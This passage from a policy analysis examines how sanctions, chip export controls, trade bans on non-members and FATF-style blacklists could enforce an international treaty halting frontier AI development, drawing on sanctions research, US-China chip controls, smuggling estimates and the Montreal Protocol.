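Sanctions enforcing an AI treaty would probably succeed less often than these averages. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, sanctions with modest aims, such as freeing a prisoner, succeeded 51% of the time, against about 30% for those meant to weaken a military power or force some other major change of policy. Sanctions worked in 46% of cases between friendly countries and 19% between adversaries, and seven of the nine successes against adversaries also involved military force or the threat of it. One of Pape's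 five surviving cases is closer to an AI treaty. In 1976, South Korea gave up a French plant that could have extracted plutonium, under pressure from the United States and Canada. But South Korea depended on American protection, and Pape calls the reasons for its decision "quite unclear".

Researchers also disagree about whether harsher sanctions work better. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of national income, compared with 1.6% for failed ones. Pape found no significant relationship in his corrected version of the earlier data. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested 18 possible explanations of success in every combination, using 262,143 statistical models. Only two factors were consistently associated with success, for both threatened and imposed sanctions: severe costs to the target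 and the involvement of an international institution. This is stronger evidence than Pape's, because he had only five clear successes. An AI treaty would therefore have one clear advantage over governments acting separately, because it would supply the institution. In Morgan and colleagues' data, sanctions by several countries succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for those by one country.

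### Threats that work and sanctions that take too long

A government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they begin. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, therefore argues that most successful coercion should end at the threat stage, so researchers who count only imposed sanctions are left with the stubborn cases. Morgan and colleagues' data partly support this, since 262 of their 576 successes, including settlements, came before anyone imposed sanctions.

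This selection effect can be large. Suppose 20 countries consider a forbidden AI project, and the threat of sanctions deters 15 of them. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop one. Anyone counting only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of one in five, even though the policy stopped 16 of the 20 projects.

Something similar seems to have happened with nuclear weapons. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, compared countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and examined the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that credibly threatened countries seeking the bomb with American sanctions. Since then, sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way, but they have deterred countries that rely on the United States for trade and protection from starting one. The countries that still started programmes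 were those least vulnerable to sanctions.

The nuclear record suggests that sanctions could deter countries such as Japan or the United Arab Emirates, which depend on American security and technology, from breaking an AI treaty. Sanctions are less likely to deter the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because their frontier AI programmes are already under way and neither depends on the other as South Korea depended on Washington. The nuclear record also suggests passing sanctions laws before anyone breaks the treaty, while potential violators can still be deterred.

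Sanctions may work too slowly once they begin. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones lasted 8.4 years. The eight cases that Pape classed as successes or couldn't settle lasted 14 months on average. At the pace estimated earlier, the warehouse's 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP nearly twice in 14 months and about seven times in 4.4 years. Half of Morgan and colleagues' cases with a known end date ended within a year, but many of those involved only a threat, and the senders didn't always succeed.

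Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose sanctions at full strength from the start, because slow escalation gives the target time to find new suppliers and rally its public. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, draws the same lesson from cases between Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A government that started with visa bans and escalated one step at a time would be making this mistake. Mild measures suit small or disputed breaches, but a large secret training run calls for severe ones immediately.

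The target also has to believe that the sanctions will end if it complies. Miller (2019) recommends prompt, meaningful relief for countries that give up nuclear activities, and suggests that governments might need to set aside other quarrels with them. Under an AI treaty, governments could tie relief to something inspectors can check quickly, such as the surrender of undeclared chips. Tying it to human rights or trade policy as well would give the violator less reason to cooperate.

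Sanctions can also aim to constrain a target or signal disapproval, and UN sanctions with these aims have been nearly three times as effective as those meant to change the target's behaviour. Sanctions that make it harder for a secret AI project to pay suppliers and hire foreign engineers may delay it, giving other states more time to respond even if its government never gives in.

### Russia since 2022

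Most sanctions are imposed by a large economy on a much smaller one. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, the sender's economy was typically about 105 times the size of the target's. Russia is the best test of how sanctions affect a nuclear-armed great power with a large economy.

Within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments and Japan froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. They also cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT and banned a wide range of exports to Russia. That spring, the IMF forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% in 2022, and the World Bank forecast 11%. It shrank by between 1 and 2%, according to revised official figures, then grew by about 4% in both 2023 and 2024 as the government spent heavily on the war.

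The damage was greater than those growth rates suggest. In late 2023 the US Treasury estimated that the economy was more than 5% smaller than pre-war forecasts had implied. By the end of 2024 inflation was above 9% and the central bank's interest rate stood at 21%. A loss of 5% is well above the 3.3% average in Hufbauer and colleagues' successful cases. Yet Russia annexed four more Ukrainian regions seven months after the invasion and was still fighting at the end of 2025.

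Russia adapted mainly by finding other partners. India, which had bought almost no Russian crude before the war, came to buy more than a third of its crude there. Much of the oil travelled on old tankers with obscure owners, out of reach of Western insurers and the price cap they enforced. Companies in Turkey, the Emirates, Hong Kong and Central Asia resold Western goods to Russian buyers. Russia and China moved most of their trade into yuan and roubles. Hufbauer and colleagues call countries that help a sanctions target "black knights", and found that sanctions lasted more than 13 years on average when a major power helped the target and under six when none did.

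Supporters of the sanctions can fairly reply that the sanctions made the war more expensive and that Russia might have done more without them. A similar effect on an AI project would be at best a partial success for a treaty meant to stop it. Russia's leaders thought the war was worth more than 5% of the economy, and a government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting supremacy could easily think the same of its AI project.

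### If the violator were China or the United States

China's economy is eight or nine times the size of Russia's. A loss of 3.3% of its national income would be about $630 billion a year, more than the $400 billion penalty needed in the earlier example of a secret training run. But the value of that run was only an illustration, and other countries could not do that much harm to China without significant losses of their own. China's four largest banks are the biggest in the world by assets, and cutting one of them off would disrupt payments for its foreign customers too. China's foreign reserves exceed $3 trillion, but freezing them would unsettle every other country that keeps its savings in dollars or euros. Under a 2021 law, China can also retaliate against people and companies that help carry out foreign sanctions.

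Narrower penalties are more realistic. Governments could target the companies that supplied the warehouse, their directors and the local banks that financed it, and threaten foreign suppliers with secondary sanctions. Those measures would hurt a commercial company with customers abroad much more than a military project with a state budget.

Sanctions on the United States would face a different problem, because Washington runs much of the financial infrastructure used to enforce sanctions. The dollar is on one side of about nine in ten foreign exchange trades, and no foreign government can order New York banks to refuse an American customer. European governments could in principle make SWIFT disconnect American banks, but doing so would paralyse their own trade.

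Other countries have pressured the United States, which is the target in 103 of Morgan and colleagues' cases, more than any other country, though many of those were probably trade disputes. The 1973 Arab oil embargo is a better guide to how the United States responds to a political demand. Hufbauer and colleagues counted it as a success in their earlier edition, while Pape classed it as a failure because neither the United States nor the Netherlands agreed to change its policy on Israel. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets, and Washington agreed to lower some tariffs and suspend a new export rule. A supplier of something essential can therefore win concessions from the United States, but these were commercial concessions, much smaller than giving up a lead in AI.

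Sanctions can put pressure on American AI companies more easily than on the US government. Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, earn about half their revenue abroad, and Gulf state funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If the European Union, Japan and India closed their markets to any company involved in a forbidden training run, and the Gulf funds withheld their money, most boards would have a strong reason to refuse to take part. This would work only while private companies were doing the training for profit. If the US government took over the project and paid for it, foreign customers would have little leverage.

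Sanctions are therefore weakest against the two states whose compliance matters most. The main economic penalty for either state would come from the other, and it would cause heavy economic losses for both.

### When sanctions are legal

International law normally allows sanctions such as refusing visas, cutting aid, or refusing to trade where no treaty requires it. Lawyers call these unfriendly but lawful measures retorsion. A sanction needs a specific legal justification when it breaches an obligation to the target, such as a tariff commitment or the immunity that protects a central bank's property.

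Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states could suspend an AI treaty in response to a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty has only two members, the victim can suspend it alone. In a larger treaty, the other members can suspend it by unanimous agreement, and a single member can suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every member's position. The usual procedure requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. Because this right covers only the AI treaty, a victim could resume building frontier AI, which it may strongly want to avoid, but couldn't use Article 60 to break a separate trade agreement.

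A state whose sanctions would otherwise breach its obligations to the target would need to justify them under the law of countermeasures. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in 2001. A state injured by another's illegal act may suspend obligations it owes to the wrongdoer, but only to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance. It must first call on the wrongdoer to stop and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights in the meantime. The response must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end once the wrongdoer complies. A temporary asset freeze fits these rules better than confiscation, which is hard to reverse.

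Lawyers disagree about whether states that aren't injured by a breach can also take countermeasures. The International Law Commission left the question open in 2001 because it found few examples. There are more now, including the freezing of Russian reserves by countries that Russia hadn't attacked. Some lawyers take this practice as evidence of a new right, while Russia, China and many developing countries reject sanctions that the UN hasn't approved.

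An AI treaty could avoid most of this dispute. The commission's rules treat every party as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the others, with disarmament treaties as the standard example. A halt on superintelligence fits that description well, since one secret project would endanger or disadvantage everyone who had stopped. The drafters could settle the point by stating that any breach injures every party. That wouldn't help against a country that never joined, because it would not have breached the treaty.

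Under an exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a WTO member can take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". Similar wording covers trade in services, which would include cloud computing. The United States has long argued that each country alone decides when the exception applies. In 2019, in a case that Ukraine brought against Russia, a WTO panel ruled instead that panels can decide whether an emergency exists, while governments have wide discretion over how to respond. In 2022 another panel rejected American tariffs on steel and aluminium because it found that a global glut of the metals wasn't serious enough to count as such an emergency.

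A secret attempt to build superintelligence would probably qualify if the panel believed the danger was real, but a late report on a few dozen chips almost certainly wouldn't. Parties could agree in the AI treaty not to bring WTO cases over sanctions that follow a breach finding. Without such a promise, a violator could tie up its accusers in litigation, though the accusers could stall an adverse ruling for years by appealing it, because the WTO's appeals court is unable to sit.

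## Cutting off advanced chips

Financial sanctions put pressure on a government to stop a forbidden AI project, while an embargo on chips would slow the project whether or not the government gave in. Governments can impose an embargo through export controls, which are national licensing rules on selling sensitive goods abroad. The United States has used such controls against China's AI industry since 2022, providing four years of evidence on what a chip embargo achieves and which chips get past it.

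### From design to rental

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips with specialised software. American firms lead in both chip design and design software. A factory then uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the circuits on silicon wafers, in patterns measured in billionths of a metre. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that do this. According to MacroPolo, each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips and needs three months or more to process a batch of wafers.

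The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. TSMC joins the processor and memory into a single package. Server makers such as Super Micro and Dell build the packages into computers for data centres, whose owners often rent the computers out. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*).

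The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Stage | Who controls it | What a ban would stop | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and design software | US companies | New chip designs | Years |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | New advanced factories | Years, or months if ASML also stops servicing old machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | New processors | 3 to 6 months |
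| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Completed AI chips | Months, once stocks run out |
| Packaging and server assembly | TSMC; server makers in the US and Asia | Working servers | Weeks |
| Cloud rental | Mostly US companies | Use of chips in other countries | Hours to days |

Bans on selling chipmaking machines take effect slowly but are hard to get around. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and Feith (2026), a former White House official who favours strict controls, told the Senate that this was the clearest success of American policy. A ban on renting out chips works fastest. It is also the only ban that takes away computing power the target already uses, because the chips are in someone else's building. None of these bans would stop the 10,000 chips already running in the Chinese warehouse.

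### Getting suppliers to cooperate

No country controls the whole chip supply chain, so an embargo needs joint action by the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which also makes chipmaking equipment. The closest precedent is the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which eventually had 17 members. Members agreed on lists of sensitive goods, and any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item as an exception. COCOM had no founding treaty and couldn't punish anyone. Each government enforced the lists under its own law.

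The best-known violation shows how slowly enforcement worked. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg used false export papers to supply the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal informed COCOM in 1985, but the scandal became public only in 1987. The Soviet navy kept the machines, though Congress then barred Toshiba Machine from the American market for three years.

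Soviet computing stayed years behind the West's, but central planning also held it back, so nobody can say how much of the gap COCOM caused. COCOM's members cooperated because they feared the same adversary, and they dissolved it in 1994 after that fear had gone. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and lets each member decide what to sell.

The United States has also tried to control foreign companies without their governments' consent. In 1982 President Reagan banned European firms from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the firms to ignore him, and he lifted the ban within five months. The modern version, the foreign direct product rule, has worked much better. It requires an American licence for certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Because advanced chip factories all depend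 on American equipment, the rule covers TSMC. In 2020 the United States used it to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei lost most of its smartphone business and did not release another phone with its own new advanced chip until 2023.

### US controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of AI chips above set performance limits, along with equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips within the limits. The United States tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, which was slow at arithmetic but had memory fast enough to make it useful for running models.

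In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it that May after protests from industry and allies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping the tiers but giving better terms to partners such as India and Poland.

Dropping the rule unintentionally removed an older ban on selling to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which the Biden administration had folded into it. As a result, for about a year a Chinese company's branch in Malaysia could apparently buy chips that its head office could not. Feith reports that the Commerce Department closed this loophole with a statement on 31 May 2026.

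Meanwhile, the administration began selling exemptions. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and in August let Nvidia and AMD sell to China in return for 15% of the revenue. President Trump had first asked for 20%, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues (2025) debated whether the deal was legal, since the US constitution forbids taxes on exports. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, for a 25% share (FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025). Officials had until then refused almost all licences for such chips. In January 2026 they began judging each application separately (IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026).

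China did not rush to buy the H200. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Chinese regulators had already banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to help domestic chipmakers. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, usually legally. The House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict this, but an earlier version had stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment (2026)). On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued its own rule without waiting for Congress (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows the centre will rent significant computing power to Chinese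 companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for US-based companies, and formally repeals most of the diffusion rule.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points on an official performance scale, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a data centre can rent Chinese customers the equivalent of about 760 H100s without triggering the rule. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would reach 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's threshold for a ban, in about a month. The rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent the largest clusters, but a treaty with limits as low as MIRI's would need a much tighter rule.

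### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. One added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The other multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. Both methods draw on some of the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. The range is wide mainly because the share of smuggling that gets detected is unknown, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 10 to 80%.

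Trade statistics also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to another Epoch AI analysis. Treaty inspectors could make the same comparison for any pair of countries, though it would miss chips that both countries had mislabelled.

In the largest prosecution so far, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro in March 2026 over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers to China. Another case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers and had imported at least 136,000 of them by November 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed, it couldn't find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said that it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even if they were only as fast as H100s, 50,000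 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 46 days. A treaty body would need someone other than the seller to resolve such a discrepancy.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he added that no company could stop the smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

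Smuggling makes chips more expensive, but not by enough to stop a determined government. Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At double the 2025 price of an H100, 10,000 chips would cost about $620 million, less than 1% of the $100 billion that a secret training run was worth in the earlier example.

A treaty that included China could reduce smuggling by requiring Chinese police to look for smuggled chips. Reselling these chips is legal inside China, so American investigators lose track of them at the border. Chinese policing would help against private smugglers and against embargoed countries that buy through China, but not if the Chinese government itself were the customer.

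### Chinese chips and Chinese models

The controls have held back Chinese chipmaking more than Chinese AI. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022. The main bottleneck is memory, and without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

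Feith cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. A B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so Huawei's output would equal roughly 140,000 to 370,000 H100s. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

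The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, although far behind in chips and cloud computing. Scher and colleagues had earlier put the leading Chinese company about six months behind. A sevenfold advantage in chips has therefore given the United States a lead in models of months at most.

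The Cipher Brief argues that the chip controls spurred China to build its own chips and to get more out of each one. Feith replies that China also came to dominate solar panels and electric cars, where it faced no comparable controls, and that its AI companies openly complain of chip shortages. The production figures support Feith on chips, but The Cipher Brief has the better case on what AI systems can do, which is what a treaty is meant to limit.

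Chinese companies rent and smuggle the advanced chips they can't buy. Grunewald estimates that these two sources supply almost half of China's AI computing power. Feith says Chinese laboratories also distill American models on a large scale, which means they put huge numbers of questions to a stronger model and train their own models on the answers.

No chip embargo can stop distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, because it needs so little computing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models that it had trained on about 800,000 answers, mostly from its own larger model, R1. Suppose each answer contained 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. Training takes about six operations per token for each of a model's parameters (its internal numbers), so training a 32-billion-parameter model on one pass through the answers would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP.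 That is less than a hundredth of the MIRI draft's cap on post-training, and sixteen H100s could do it in a little over a day.

Distillation is limited because it needs a stronger model to copy. If a treaty stopped all frontier training, developers would eventually run out of better models to copy. But if the countries imposing an embargo kept building better models, the embargoed country would have something new to copy every few months.

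### Growth stops, but the chips remain

Suppose a country has 1 million H100-equivalents, imports 500,000 a year and makes 200,000 at home. After two years of normal trade it would have 2.4 million. Under a complete embargo it would have 1.4 million, because it would keep its original million and go on making its own:

| Years of embargo | Without embargo | With embargo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
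| 1 | 1.7 million | 1.2 million | 29% |
| 2 | 2.4 million | 1.4 million | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5 million | 2.0 million | 56% |

If smugglers replaced 30% of the lost imports, the country's stock after two years would be 1.7 million instead of 1.4 million. If 5% of the chips failed each year, it would be about 1.3 million. An embargo prevents more growth when the market is growing fast. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has been multiplying by about 2.5 each year (Epoch AI's *AI chips*). If the country's imports would have grown at that rate, from 500,000 in the first year to 1.25 million in the second, two years of embargo would leave it with 1.4 million instead of 3.15 million.

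A chip embargo doesn't prevent a violation by a country that already has a large stock. A million H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under three days, and Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To remove that capacity, other states would have to make China surrender chips, put them under monitoring, or disable them through switches built in at the factory. An embargo is more useful against a country that has few chips, or for keeping a country's stock from outgrowing its rivals' during a long dispute.

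The effect of a chip cutoff also depends on how fast the target can learn to make its own chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States will have than Chinese companies in 2030 under two scenarios. In the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips from large American cloud providers. In the second, it strictly enforces its controls on smuggling and rental and withdraws the H200 licences.

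| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rental through US companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth leaves the same gap as loose enforcement with slow growth. In the nearer term, American policy matters more. Strict enforcement widens the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12 times, because China can't build factories that quickly. Rhodium Group expects actual policy to fall between strict and loose enforcement. If so, an embargo would be most effective in its first few years, and controls on chipmaking machines would largely determine how long it stayed effective.

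### China's counter-embargo

China can retaliate by withholding minerals. In December 2024, it responded to American chip curbs by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these minerals in products from chips to military equipment. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). In April 2025, China also began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them.

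The rare-earth controls worked much faster than the chip controls. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week that May because it was short of magnets. A car factory needs more magnets every week, whereas a data centre can use the same chips for years. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US let Nvidia resume sales to China in exchange for renewed mineral shipments.

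China threatened wider rare-earth controls in October 2025, then agreed to a truce with the United States on October 30. Washington suspended its new affiliates rule, which would have extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted company. In return, Beijing paused its new rare-earth controls (TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025)). According to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the US administration also held back from punishing Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce.

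The truce has so far survived the November 2026 rule on rented chips. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the two presidents' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antymony ban. The pause on the additional rare-earth controls expires on 10 January 2027, so Beijing can soon retaliate by letting it lapse.

This mutual dependence could help a treaty between the two powers, because cutting off China's minerals is one of the few penalties in the previous section that could hurt the United States. A cutoff would harm American manufacturing more than American AI, though, since existing data centres would keep running. China's leverage would also weaken if the United States found other suppliers, but Asia Society expects replacing even part of those supply chains to take many years and cost hundreds of billions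 of dollars.

The two governments might give up their penalties in exchange for other concessions. In 2025 they settled a dispute over chips and minerals by both suspending controls, and neither changed how it developed AI. They could do the same after a breach of an AI treaty if they considered a factory shutdown more urgent than a secret training run.

### Controls meant for competition

The American controls have never been part of an agreement to limit AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes them as half of a strategy to push China back while the United States races towards artificial general intelligence. The Commerce Department says the November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions, and its announcement offers China no way to have those restrictions lifted (BIS (2026)).

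This limits what we can learn from the controls about treaty enforcement. They are good evidence of how chips get past export restrictions and which parts of the supply chain are hardest to replace. But we can learn little from them about whether a government would give up a forbidden AI project to end an embargo, because Washington has never made that offer. Supplier countries might also cooperate more readily with a treaty they had signed than with a policy meant to keep America ahead. Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China large amounts of chipmaking equipment.

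The competitive and safety arguments for chip controls have started to overlap. Rhodium Group notes that Anthropic and others who want to limit the speed of AI development also want tight controls, so that China has to slow down as well. An embargo used this way gives the United States time to develop AI more slowly without needing China's agreement, but China would have no reason to see it as anything but an attempt to win.

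In October 2026 Simon Goldstein and Salib argued that the United States should be prepared to throttle China unless it accepts a deal that slows both countries. Chip controls are the obvious tool for this. Their proposal would add a condition that China could meet, which the controls now lack. The record of sanctions also suggests that a threat may achieve more than an embargo already in force.

One objection is that mixing safety with trade would confirm Beijing's suspicions. A few weeks before the proposal appeared, Thorbecke (2026) argued in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that AI safety talks should stay separate from the economic contest. She cites a warning from a Chinese social media account affiliated with state television that such talks could become another attempt to contain China. Separate talks may be easier to start, but they would leave Washington with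 little to offer or threaten if China refused a binding limit.

A harder problem is that China may not believe Washington's threats or promises. The US government has lifted chip restrictions in exchange for 15 or 25% of the revenue, which shows that it may prefer the money. Many supporters of the restrictions want to keep them permanently, so China might doubt that complying would end them. China could also respond to the threat with its own controls on minerals, as it did in 2025.

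Rewarding China with more American chips for slowing its AI development would give it more capacity to break the deal. Renting chips to China would be safer than selling them, because the provider could monitor large training runs and cut off access within hours of a breach. But renting would keep China dependent on the United States, a dependence Beijing has been trying to avoid by discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies would need some protection against losing access over an unrelated trade dispute, such as a rule that providers could cut them off only after an independent finding of breach.

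## Bringing in or isolating states that do not join

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can't impose duties on a country that never agreed to it. Nordhaus (2015) concludes from this rule in *Climate Clubs* that all international agreements are "essentially voluntary". If Brazil stayed out of MIRI's draft treaty and trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, it would not be breaking any promise.

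Article XII, the penalty clause of the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lets members act against any state that pursues superintelligence "in violation of" the draft, whether or not that state has joined. A state can't violate a treaty it never joined, so the clause settles only what members have agreed among themselves. It wouldn't excuse sanctions that broke members' other promises to that state.

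Members can regulate their own trade and citizens. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft contains "do-not-assist" rules, which would make it illegal for members' companies and citizens to fund, equip or provide training for banned research anywhere. An engineer from a member country who moved to a laboratory doing such research in a non-member country would risk arrest. But these rules would not oblige the non-member's government to close the laboratory. Members would have to persuade or pay that country to join, or isolate it.

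### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The best precedent for shutting out holdouts is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. Every UN member has now joined, partly because the protocol bans members from trading these chemicals with non-members.

*Article 4* of the Montreal Protocol, published by the UN Environment Programme, introduced the ban in stages. Within a year of the protocol's entry into force, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. Within three years they had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then stop importing those too. Within five years they had to consider banning imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993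 they decided that such a ban wasn't practical, since a finished board looks the same whichever solvent cleaned it. Amendments added more chemicals and required all members to stop exporting CFCs to non-members from 1993.

Without the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, an outsider could have enjoyed the benefits of a healthier ozone layer while attracting the factories that members were closing. The ban cut outsiders off from customers and suppliers in member countries, and these losses grew with each country that joined. The protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, so the ban covered most of the market from the start. South Korea, which exported cars and appliances and had begun making its own CFCs, joined in 1992, partly to protect those exports.

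An outsider could also keep trading if it reported its data and members agreed that it was meeting the limits, so the ban penalized using the chemicals rather than refusing to sign. Under UNEP's published text of the amended treaty, a member that rejects the limits on a newly added chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical. An AI treaty that lowered its compute thresholds over time could use the same rule to stop members from keeping the old ones.

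Several other factors helped the trade ban bring countries in. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country acted, compliance would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund for poorer countries' switch to substitutes, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

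Persuading countries to halt frontier AI would be harder than persuading them to give up CFCs. They could still have refrigerators without CFCs, but nothing would replace the power they hoped to gain from superintelligence. Specialised systems for medicine or driving would provide only some of the benefits. The CFC ban also didn't stop a black market in the 1990s. The treaty's members responded by requiring licences for all imports and exports of the chemicals, a system described in the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*.

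### Blacklists without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, pressures non-members without relying on a treaty. Its roughly 40 members write standards against money laundering and publish lists of countries that fall short of them. FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in its wider network.

In October 2026, the Financial Action Task Force's black list contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA. The task force asks governments to close North Korean banks' foreign branches and the accounts those banks use for international payments. It also asks for countermeasures against Iran, such as restrictions on new bank branches, but asks only for extra checks on business with Myanmar.

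A longer grey list covers countries that have promised to fix specific weaknesses by agreed dates. The task force doesn't ask for extra checks on these countries, and it discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers, but banks decide for themselves how much risk to take. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that after the October meeting, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit told American banks to consider the lists when reviewing their procedures. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. The United Arab Emirates, now a major buyer of AI chips, went on the grey list in 2022, tightened its rules and came off in 2024.

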